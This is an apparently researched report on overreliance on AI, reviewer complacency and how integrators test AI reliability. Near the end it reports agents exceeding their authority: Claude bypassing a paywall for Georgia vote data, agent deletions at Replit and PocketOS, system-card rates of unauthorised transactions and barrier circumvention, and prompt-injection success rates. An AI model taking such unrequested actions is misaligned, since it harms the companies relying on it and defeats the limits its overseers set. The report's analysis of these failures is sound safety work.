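The real time savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, presumably the ones where they expected it to help most. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time. METR thinks developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much.

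*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, when it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. Anyone who still cites the first trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is relying on results from tools nearly two years old, and agents have improved greatly since.

Developers could apparently tell, to some extent, where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second experiment and found a 6% saving overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving.

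Workers may not know how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that are quick to do but not very important, such as building an unneeded dashboard. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

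So programmers who believe AI saves them time are now probably right, but they may still be wrong about how much. The same could be true of small everyday jobs. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) concludes that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, such as finding another word for "enjoy".

### Doctors who felt faster

The study of 252 doctors with AI scribes shows that doctors can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, even when it does save time. Lobentanzer reports that doctors who used the scribe more spent less time on notes. Each extra 10% of visits with the scribe went with about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour, so using it for every visit might save around five minutes an hour. But the doctors' impressions didn't match the measured change, so a hospital that asked them whether to renew the contract would find out that they liked the scribe without learning whose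 time it had saved.

Some reported gaps between perceived and measured benefits are smaller than they look. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed that users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most users reported saving hours a week. Over five days the logged saving comes to 68 minutes, so a doctor who reported saving two hours would be overestimating by a factor of less than two. The comparison is also inexact, because the logs covered only heavy users and the survey asked about work outside clinic hours.

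AI scribes may also save more time in some departments than in others. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency doctors spent 28% less time on documentation per patient when they used a scribe, a saving of about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use it, so part of the difference may come from which patients they used it for.

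### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Misjudging how much time a system saves wastes money, but misjudging its accuracy is more dangerous, because how accurate people think it is determines how hard they look for mistakes. Automation complacency is not just a matter of laziness, since even conscientious reviewers struggle to catch errors when they are rare.

Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. If 10% of outputs are wrong, two out of three suspicions are justified. If 0.1% are wrong, fewer than two in 100 are. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second will spend weeks investigating correct outputs and will naturally start to let small doubts go. Little corrects this habit, because a missed error looks exactly like a correct output until somebody is harmed.

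As a system improves, its obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, so a larger share of the remaining errors look right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this makes errors harder to detect as AI becomes more capable. Examples of such plausible errors include the false quotations from real cases that courts now find in legal briefs.

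### When 65% looks like 70%

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out mathematically how a small error in someone's belief can change how much they check. In their standard example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and an AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker can do the task by hand, hand it to the AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand, again with a 75% chance of success. The success rate after handing over is therefore:

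p + (1 − p) × c × 0.75

Here p is the AI's success rate and c is the share of its errors that the worker catches. That share rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort catches less than the one before:

c = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as)

The worker's effort is s, from 0 to 1, and a is their skill at checking. A success is worth 8 points to the worker and a failure costs 6, so the difference between them is 14. If doing the task by hand costs 1 point of effort, the worker's gain from handing it over is:

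9.5 × (1 − p) × c − s − 14 × (0.75 − p) + 1

The terms are, in order, the benefit of catching errors, the effort of looking for them, the loss from using an AI that is worse than the worker, and the labour saved.

The worker has to decide based on what they believe the AI's success rate is. Without any checking, a worker who knows that the AI succeeds 65% of the time expects to lose 0.4 points by handing the task over, so they do it by hand. A worker who thinks the rate is 70% expects to gain 0.3 points, so they hand it over. The table shows what four workers would do and how often the task would actually succeed.

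| Skill at checking (a) | Believes 60% | Believes 65% (correct) | Believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | By hand: 75% | By hand: 75% | Hands over, no checks: 65% |
| 0.3 | By hand: 75% | By hand: 75% | Hands over, catches 24% of errors: 71% |
| 0.5 | By hand: 75% | Hands over, catches 45%: 77% | Hands over, catches 41%: 76% |
| 1 | Hands over, catches 64%: 82% | Hands over, catches 61%: 81% | Hands over, catches 58%: 80% |

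Overestimating the AI by five percentage points lowers the worst checker's success rate by ten points. The best checker becomes slightly less careful and loses about one point. Underestimating the AI also lowers the success rate of the worker with a skill of 0.5, who does the task by hand instead of with the AI's help.

An accurate belief isn't always enough, because the worker and the employer want different things. Suppose the task takes 2 points of effort by hand instead of 1. The worst checker then hands it over unchecked even when they know the correct figure of 65%, because saving the labour matters more to them than avoiding the extra failures. Most of the harm from those failures falls on the employer.

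The same conflict appears when the AI is very good. With a manual cost of 1 point again, even the best checker in the table stops checking once they believe the AI is right more than about 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues assume that success and failure matter more to the employer than to the worker, and under their figures the employer would want that worker to keep checking until the AI is right about 99% of the time. Between about 95% and 99%, a worker who is neither lazy nor misinformed can still skip checks that the employer wants.

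These numbers are illustrative, and people don't calculate how carefully to read a document. The model also treats every failure as equally bad, so it can't represent a system whose rare errors are disastrous. Its main use is to show that a reviewer's behaviour can change abruptly. An employer who measures the success rate before introducing an AI, and assumes that staff will stay as careful, could be very wrong.

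Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. By a strict standard, the clinician was right in 17 cases when working alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI by itself was right in 14. The assisted readings took about a third less time. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, who gets faster and slightly less accurate with help, though a difference of two cases doesn't prove anything about clinicians in general.

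### Less time and less practice

Organisations that introduce AI often make reviewers' jobs harder, because a tool that produces drafts faster gives them more to read. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings, and the teams may also have changed in other ways. Still, if review takes longer and managers have already planned around the expected savings, either reviews will become less thorough or work will be delayed.

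When Huang and colleagues add a time limit to their model, some workers who would have done the task themselves delegate it to the AI and don't check the result, because they don't have time to do the work or check it properly. Telling people in that position to be more careful won't help. The second review at Sullivan & Cromwell failed to stop false citations, and a reviewer who has one hour for a brief that takes five hours to check can't do much better.

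Reviewers also miss more errors when their skill declines. If the best checker in the table had to use the AI but their checking skill fell from 1 to 0.3, they would catch 29% of its errors instead of 61%. People learn to recognise mistakes largely by doing the work, so a reviewer who no longer does it may gradually lose the ability to review it. A driver who rarely has to steer faces a similar problem.

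The evidence that using AI weakens people's skills is better for learners than for experts. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for the others. In another study, programmers who used AI understood the code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it. These results suggest that junior staff who learn the job with AI today may be weaker reviewers in ten years, when their experienced colleagues have retired. They don't show that experienced professionals will lose the skills they already have.

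### Counting overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to measure how common overreliance on AI has become. They used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, by whether people had relied on AI without adequate checks. They counted a case only if all three models classified it as overreliance, which left 147, or 11%.

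The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did the number of AI incidents of every kind. The researchers describe overreliance as a sustained share of the total, so the rise is not evidence that people have become more careless each time they use AI. The counts also depend on what journalists and volunteers notice, because they come from reports to a public database.

The models' labels are another weakness. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 78. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The researcher disagreed with about three in ten of the models' overreliance labels. The paper also describes the sample as half positive by the models' labels, but its results put the positive share at 37%.

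The models also missed cases. In the sample, the human found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had cleared. If that rate held across the database, there would be about 200 more cases among the incidents they rejected, and the true total would be roughly twice 147. The trend could still be right if the models made the same mistakes every year, but the 11% is close to a guess. (It would be ironic to rely on it heavily.)

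### Do training, warnings and shown uncertainty help?

Experience alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. People learn from practice when they find out how well they did, and most users of AI never find out.

Knowing about the problem may help a little. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspects they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, training might help others do the same. But the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may have been different.

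Steyvers and colleagues ran a further experiment with 179 people to test whether the model's wording could help. The models began their explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then looked only at answers where the wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately. For those answers, people's confidence tracked accuracy considerably better.

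Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, however, didn't become more accurate. A participant who learned that the model was unsure of a physics question still lacked the knowledge to answer it. In an office, the warning might be valuable because somebody could send the doubtful answers to an expert, but the experiment didn't test that.

The result also shows why a general warning is weak. A notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

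Ibrahim and colleagues recommend other measures, including lessons about AI's limits and interfaces that slow people down before important decisions. They acknowledge that evidence on overreliance on language models is still limited, partly because researchers lack good ways to measure it. Huang and colleagues suggest paying workers for checking as well as for results. In their model, this makes more people check, but it works only if the employer can tell real checking from clicking "approve".

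### When people trust a system too little

Telling staff to distrust AI whenever they are in doubt can also lead to errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

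Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use a superior system. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. These people seemed to give its mistakes more weight than the human's. The survey by Vafa and colleagues is consistent with this. According to the researchers' predictions, people were more likely to revise their opinion of a model after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

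The same people can trust AI too much and too little because they judge it by the errors they happen to see. Someone using a fairly reliable system may go months without noticing a failure and become complacent, or may see one in the first week and give up on a tool that would have served them well.

How much people lose by not using an AI assistant depends on how good they already are at the work. Lobentanzer describes a study of 5,172 customer support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. The least experienced staff gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work sometimes fell. A new employee who refused the assistant on principle would therefore give up a great deal, though a veteran might be right to ignore it.

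## Which tests show what a system can reliably do in use?

The new employee and the veteran can't easily tell from experience whether to follow the AI assistant, but their employer can measure how reliable it is, because it has the real cases and knows how much harm a mistake does. The employer can't safely rely on someone else's measurements, as the hospitals that tested Epic's first sepsis model found.

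### Deciding how many failures are tolerable

An integrator should start by estimating how many times the system will be used. Suppose an insurer expects a chatbot to answer 100,000 questions a year about what its policies cover. The insurer could tolerate 1,000 wrong answers, but only 10 that leave a customer uninsured. It therefore needs two limits, 1% for all errors and 0.01% for serious ones. It should write both down before the test so nobody can adjust them to fit the score.

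The insurer also has to define a good answer. In early 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI search answered American voters' questions, and found no factual errors in 402 responses. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates 88.9% of the time. All the people it named were real candidates, so it would have passed a test that checked only for false statements. At least 79 of the 402 responses were just lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be false.

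The tolerable error rate also depends on how often the insurer's own staff give wrong answers. Medical researchers often set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than current practice a new method can be and still be acceptable.

### Testing on the organisation's own cases

The insurer can then draw a random sample of real questions and have experts answer them without seeing the chatbot's output. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

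A random sample also includes few unusual cases. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, about 15 of 300 sampled questions will be in Spanish. Even if all 15 answers are right, the failure rate on Spanish questions could plausibly be as high as 18%. The insurer should add more Spanish questions and report them separately, so that they don't distort the overall rate. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used a similar design, testing each of six chatbots with 400 prompts in English and Spanish, covering ten states.

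Next, the insurer should repeat and reword the questions. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two requests that an agent should treat alike. To score an agent, they divided its accuracy on reworded requests by its normal accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 90% to 72% would score 0.8. An integrator can do the same with a few dozen of its own cases. Asking 30 questions ten times each shows how consistent the answers are, but it still covers only 30 questions and doesn't show how the system would handle others.

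### What 300 successes in a row can show

If a system fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

After 300 successes and no failures, a system's failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

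| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

If one trial fails, ruling out a 1% rate takes about 475 trials instead of 300. With two failures it takes about 630.

The insurer can check its 1% limit with 300 questions, which is 50 hours of work if an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer. Checking its 0.01% limit for serious errors would take 30,000 questions and 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's time. This kind of test is wholly impractical for the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, because a thousand planes would have to fly non-stop for more than 340 years without a catastrophe.

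Engineers in such industries therefore study how each part can fail and what would happen next, as well as counting failures. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible failures in reactors. Such analysis is much harder with a language model, because developers often can't foresee its specific failures. In a high-stakes use, testing will rarely show that the model alone is safe enough, so the integrator needs something outside the model to stop a failure from doing harm.

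The rule of three also holds only if the test cases resemble real use and the graders notice every failure. If graders notice only 30% of failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 3.3%.

The failure rate may be far below 1%, and someone who refused to use a chatbot for routine questions until it had passed 30,000 trials would be relying on it too little.

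### A separate limit on severity

Suppose one refund agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong by $20. A second agent never gets a refund wrong, but once in 10,000 uses it deletes customer records, which costs $500,000 each time. The first agent's errors cost an average of 20 cents per use, and the second's cost $50. Yet in a test of 300 cases, the first agent has a 95% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a 97% chance of a perfect score.

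Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint. But their severity scale gives a serious violation only four times the weight of a minor one, while in this example the deletion costs 25,000 times as much as a wrong refund. A score can't easily represent differences that large. It is simpler to cap the worst loss, for example by having a person approve refunds over $100 and giving the agent no way to delete records.

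### Running the system alongside current practice

In a silent run, the system processes live cases while staff work as usual and nobody acts on its output. This lets the integrator compare the system with its staff on real inputs, at no risk to customers. The system saves no work during the run, and somebody still has to grade the answers. Grading only the cases where the system and the staff disagree takes less work, but misses those where both give the same wrong answer. If the system is an agent, the integrator also has to block its actions, so a silent run can't show their consequences.

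One breast screening study came close to this design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The comparison with the radiologists was fair, but the run wasn't fully silent because the AI could affect a woman's care.

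A silent run also can't show what staff will do once they see the output. They may follow bad advice, ignore good advice or gradually stop checking. The integrator can find this out only by putting the system to use, preferably in stages. If a system with a 1% failure rate handles 1,000 cases in its first month instead of 100,000, it fails about 10 times instead of 1,000. Starting small helps only if somebody looks for those failures before the next stage.

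Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, analysed 138 conference talks by people who build agents and found that teams increasingly start with simple tasks and widen an agent's autonomy gradually. The talks don't show how many failures this approach prevents.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of testing people and AI together is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and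 the software marked suspicious areas for them.

The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

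In the trial, the AI-supported method detected a larger share of cancers (p = 0.031) with no more false alarms. The method also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The result for interval cancers is weaker. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and 18% is just inside it, so they could conclude that using AI wasn't unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, which is more than the trial can support.

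The trial also doesn't establish how much the extra detection helps women. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while another 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early can save lives, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, which is encouraging. However, a two-year follow-up is too short to show whether fewer women die.

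Miranda Gómez lists other limits. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it didn't assess cost-effectiveness. It also can't show whether radiologists will still look as carefully after ten years with the software.

Results from Germany and Denmark are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. Neither study randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so other differences may have contributed.

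MASAI is useful to hospitals because it tested the whole workflow. A test of the software alone would have measured how well its scores separate cancers from healthy tissue, but not whether radiologists would act on its marks, or whether one radiologist with AI would miss cancers that two without it would have caught. The result applies only to the workflow tested, so a clinic that used the same software to replace both radiologists couldn't cite MASAI as evidence that this was safe.

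### Testing the version that people use

Companies build models into their own software through a developer interface (API), while the public mostly uses the developer's website or app. Test results for one may not hold for the other. The website may have safety controls that the API lacks, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide.

A model can behave very differently through its API than in its chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes 56 long conversations that tested whether ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 encourage delusions and conspiracy theories, and the results differed greatly between the two. In an older test by Proof News, Claude's API version declined to answer whether climate change is a hoax and claimed there were reasonable arguments on several sides, while the consumer chatbot firmly rejected the idea.

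Which interface to test depends on who will use the result. An insurer that builds its own chatbot uses the API, so a test of the website could make the model look safer than it will be in the insurer's product. The insurer should test the exact combination it plans to release, including the model version, instructions, search tool and any filters.

Test results also depend on the date and the questions. States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and none a few months later. The chatbot may have improved, but the earlier round also covered six states instead of three, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

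### Monitoring and retesting

A system can change after release even if the integrator does nothing. Around 2 February 2026, midway through States United's study, Google's AI search began answering many voting questions with a list of links. Its answers had averaged about 225 words, but many were now nine words long. Models can also drift in less obvious ways. MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign, and the traits the models associated with the candidates shifted over time (Fortune, 2025).

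An integrator can monitor a system by carefully checking a random sample of its output every week. Small samples can take weeks to reveal a problem. If staff check 100 answers a week and the failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, they will find about three failures a week instead of one, which could be chance. Over four weeks they will find about 12 instead of 4, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

After an update, the integrator should run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version.

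A hospital that compared only the totals would miss the cancers that the new version scored lower. The new version raised 58 of these cancers to the highest score but lowered 11 that the old version had put there. Under a rule like MASAI's, those 11 would have gone to one radiologist instead of two. The number of interval cancers with the highest score barely changed, from 90 of 200 to 89, but 23 had moved up to that score and 24 had moved down from it, together almost a quarter of the 200.

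The new version also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, 963 compared with 774 for the old version. This could cause more false alarms, depending on how radiologists respond to the scores, but a test on stored images can't measure their response.

### Checking citations automatically

Testing estimates how many errors a system makes. Other methods, such as having software check the output, are meant to keep those errors from doing harm. Princeton CITP planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. The best model, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web, found 82.8% of them overall.

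| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| Case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| Quotation is wrong | 82.6% |
| Page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so better access to court records would help more than a better model. GPT-5 also found over ten human errors in the briefs.

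These are good results for the errors in *Farris*, which a simple database search would miss. But Princeton CITP's summary doesn't give the cost of a check or the rate of false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of correct citations, a firm with 980 correct citations and 20 bad ones would get 49 false alarms and catch about 17 of the bad ones. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those a model makes by itself.

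The tool could make things worse if lawyers check less carefully. If it removes 83% of the bad citations, but lawyers go from missing 10% of the bad citations they see to missing 70%, slightly more get through than before (about 12% of the original total, up from 10%).

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A system can also decline to answer, or pass a case to a person, when it is likely to be wrong. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a rule based on an organisation's own records. The system passes a decision to a person if the records contain too few similar situations, if staff did very different things in those situations, or if too much money is at stake.

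They tried the rule on records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. When they included the item's type and value in the description of each situation, 12.5% of decisions had fewer than 1,000 precedents. They then built a simple simulated agent that always took the most common next step. The share of past cases in which staff took that step predicted the agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

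The cost formula adds the cost of automated decisions, the cost of human decisions, and the losses from the remaining errors. Suppose an automated decision costs 10 cents, a human decision costs $5, and an error costs $100. The system makes 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and people correct every error that reaches them.

| Decisions handed over | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $4,100 |
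| 100 chosen well, including half the errors | 20 | $2,590 |
| 500 chosen well, including 36 of the errors | 4 | $2,950 |
| 100 chosen at random | 36 | $4,190 |

Handing too many cases to a person wastes money, and handing over cases at random is worse than handing over none. The method depends on how well the system can identify its own likely errors, and this ability was still uneven in the newest agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Handovers also add up over a long job. If a system hands over 10% of decisions and each purchase takes six decisions, only 53% of purchases go through without a person.

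The evidence for this method is thin. Pal and Bhattacharya's agent wasn't a language model, and they counted a step as correct if it matched what staff had done, even though staff don't always do the right thing. Published figures on how often current chatbots hand the right cases to staff in real customer service seem to be scarce. States United's results suggest that chatbots are best at referring people elsewhere when they lack the information to answer. ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, where the correct answer depends on an address it doesn't have, but in only 33.6% of its other answers.

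### Limiting what an agent can do

Permissions work even when an agent doesn't recognise that it is making a mistake. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to get vote counts from the US state of Georgia, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. Claude had requested a token to query a dashboard whose data normally costs money, but it didn't open or change any voter registration records. Georgia officials dispute the paywall account and say the data was free on a public site, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). On either account, Claude took a step nobody had asked for, and Anthropic has since blocked similar actions.

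An integrator can prevent this kind of surprise by letting an agent contact only listed websites. The case for such limits rests mainly on how they work and on incidents like those at Replit and PocketOS, where narrower permissions would have stopped the deletions. Nobody needs a trial to show that a read-only account can't delete a database. But permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it does have, for instance by paying an allowed refund to the wrong customer.

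The drawbacks of limiting an agent's permissions are less clear. Someone has to set up the permissions and keep them current, and an agent that constantly asks for approval may save little time or lead people to click "yes" out of habit. No one seems to have measured well how much useful work such limits prevent.

### Is thorough testing too slow?

One objection to long tests is that developers now replace their models every few months, so the results may describe a system that nobody uses any more. MASAI, for example, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, more than a year after a new version of Transpara became available.

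Waiting can also do harm. By MASAI's figures, screening with AI finds about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women. If early treatment helps many of the women with these additional cancers, a rule that nobody may use a system until a five-year trial is over would be a form of under-reliance that does harm each year it delays use.

But the integrator doesn't have to repeat most of the testing work for each model. It can reuse the test cases and the agreed right answers, which are slow to produce. After an update, it can run the new version on the old cases and have experts look mainly at the answers that changed in substance. If 30 answers out of 300 changed, grading them takes 5 hours instead of 50. The integrator should add new cases regularly, because the old ones may leak into training data or stop resembling current work. It can often keep the old version running while it tests the new one,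 although developers eventually retire old models.

Slow tests can also produce useful results early. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen, years before anyone could count all the interval cancers.

The objection is strongest for questions about how people behave. Replaying stored cases takes little time, but finding out whether staff become complacent can take months or years, and a much better model may change their behaviour again. An integrator that can't wait that long has to rely on monitoring and on limits that hold whichever model it uses. That is enough for a chatbot that suggests restaurants. If one failure could kill someone, the release of a new model every few months is a reason to update less often.

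## Do disclosure rules and liability make claims more accurate?

An integrator that can't afford long tests must rely more on what developers and vendors tell it. Regulators can make those companies publish more about their systems and can act against false claims. Courts and contracts decide who pays when a claim is wrong. How much these measures improve safety depends mainly on whether they correct the integrator's belief about what a system can do before it drops a check. Compensation two years later comes too late for that, though the prospect of paying it may make sellers more careful.

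### What an integrator can learn from a system card

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what limits it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both came out in the first days of September 2026.

An insurer can't use the GPT-6 Astra system card to work out how often a chatbot built on the model would give customers false information. OpenAI measured factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and it warns that the resulting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also found that Astra makes substantially fewer of these errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company can use that comparison to estimate its error rate with Astra only if it already knows its rate with Sol.

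Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions from 41 subjects, without web search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which a model could get by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 21.5% wrong. The insurer would much prefer the first model. Anthropic also publishes the breakdown, and notes that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. But the insurer's chatbot would look up policies in a database, which this test didn't cover.

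Most customers can't buy Mythos 5.1. They get Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards. When a safeguard blocks a request, such as one about biology, an older model may answer instead. A biotech company that has read the newer model's scores could therefore sometimes get answers from the older one.

The cards are more useful to companies that build agents. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted harmful outcomes that nobody had asked for. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must ask the user before acting.

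| Outcome with GPT-6 Astra | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in routine office work. An integrator can still use them to decide where to put its own limits. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in about one in 23 of the relevant tests, and the policy had no visible effect on data leaks.

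In another test, the agent ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. But PocketOS needed this kind of information before its agent went looking for another password, because a company that knows its agent may try to get around a barrier will close the other routes too.

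Choosing which result to quote matters as much as ever. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions attackers had hidden in outside content. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who got 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time. The two figures come from different attacks and measure different things, so both can be right. An integrator whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers should plan around the 8.5% figure.

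### Are the cards complete, and does anyone read them?

Readers can't rely on a disclosed figure that keeps changing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then returned to 4.2% by the next evening. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

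OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how the test is run. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a good reason to report the 4.2% figure with a margin of error. If the test had 400 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 7%. With 4,000 questions, the range would be about 3.6% to 4.9%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out which range applies.

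The software supporting a model can change its score by far more than the margin of error. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard ones. OpenAI discloses that its published scores are the maximum at any level of effort, so an integrator that runs the model on a cheaper setting cannot assume it will perform as well.

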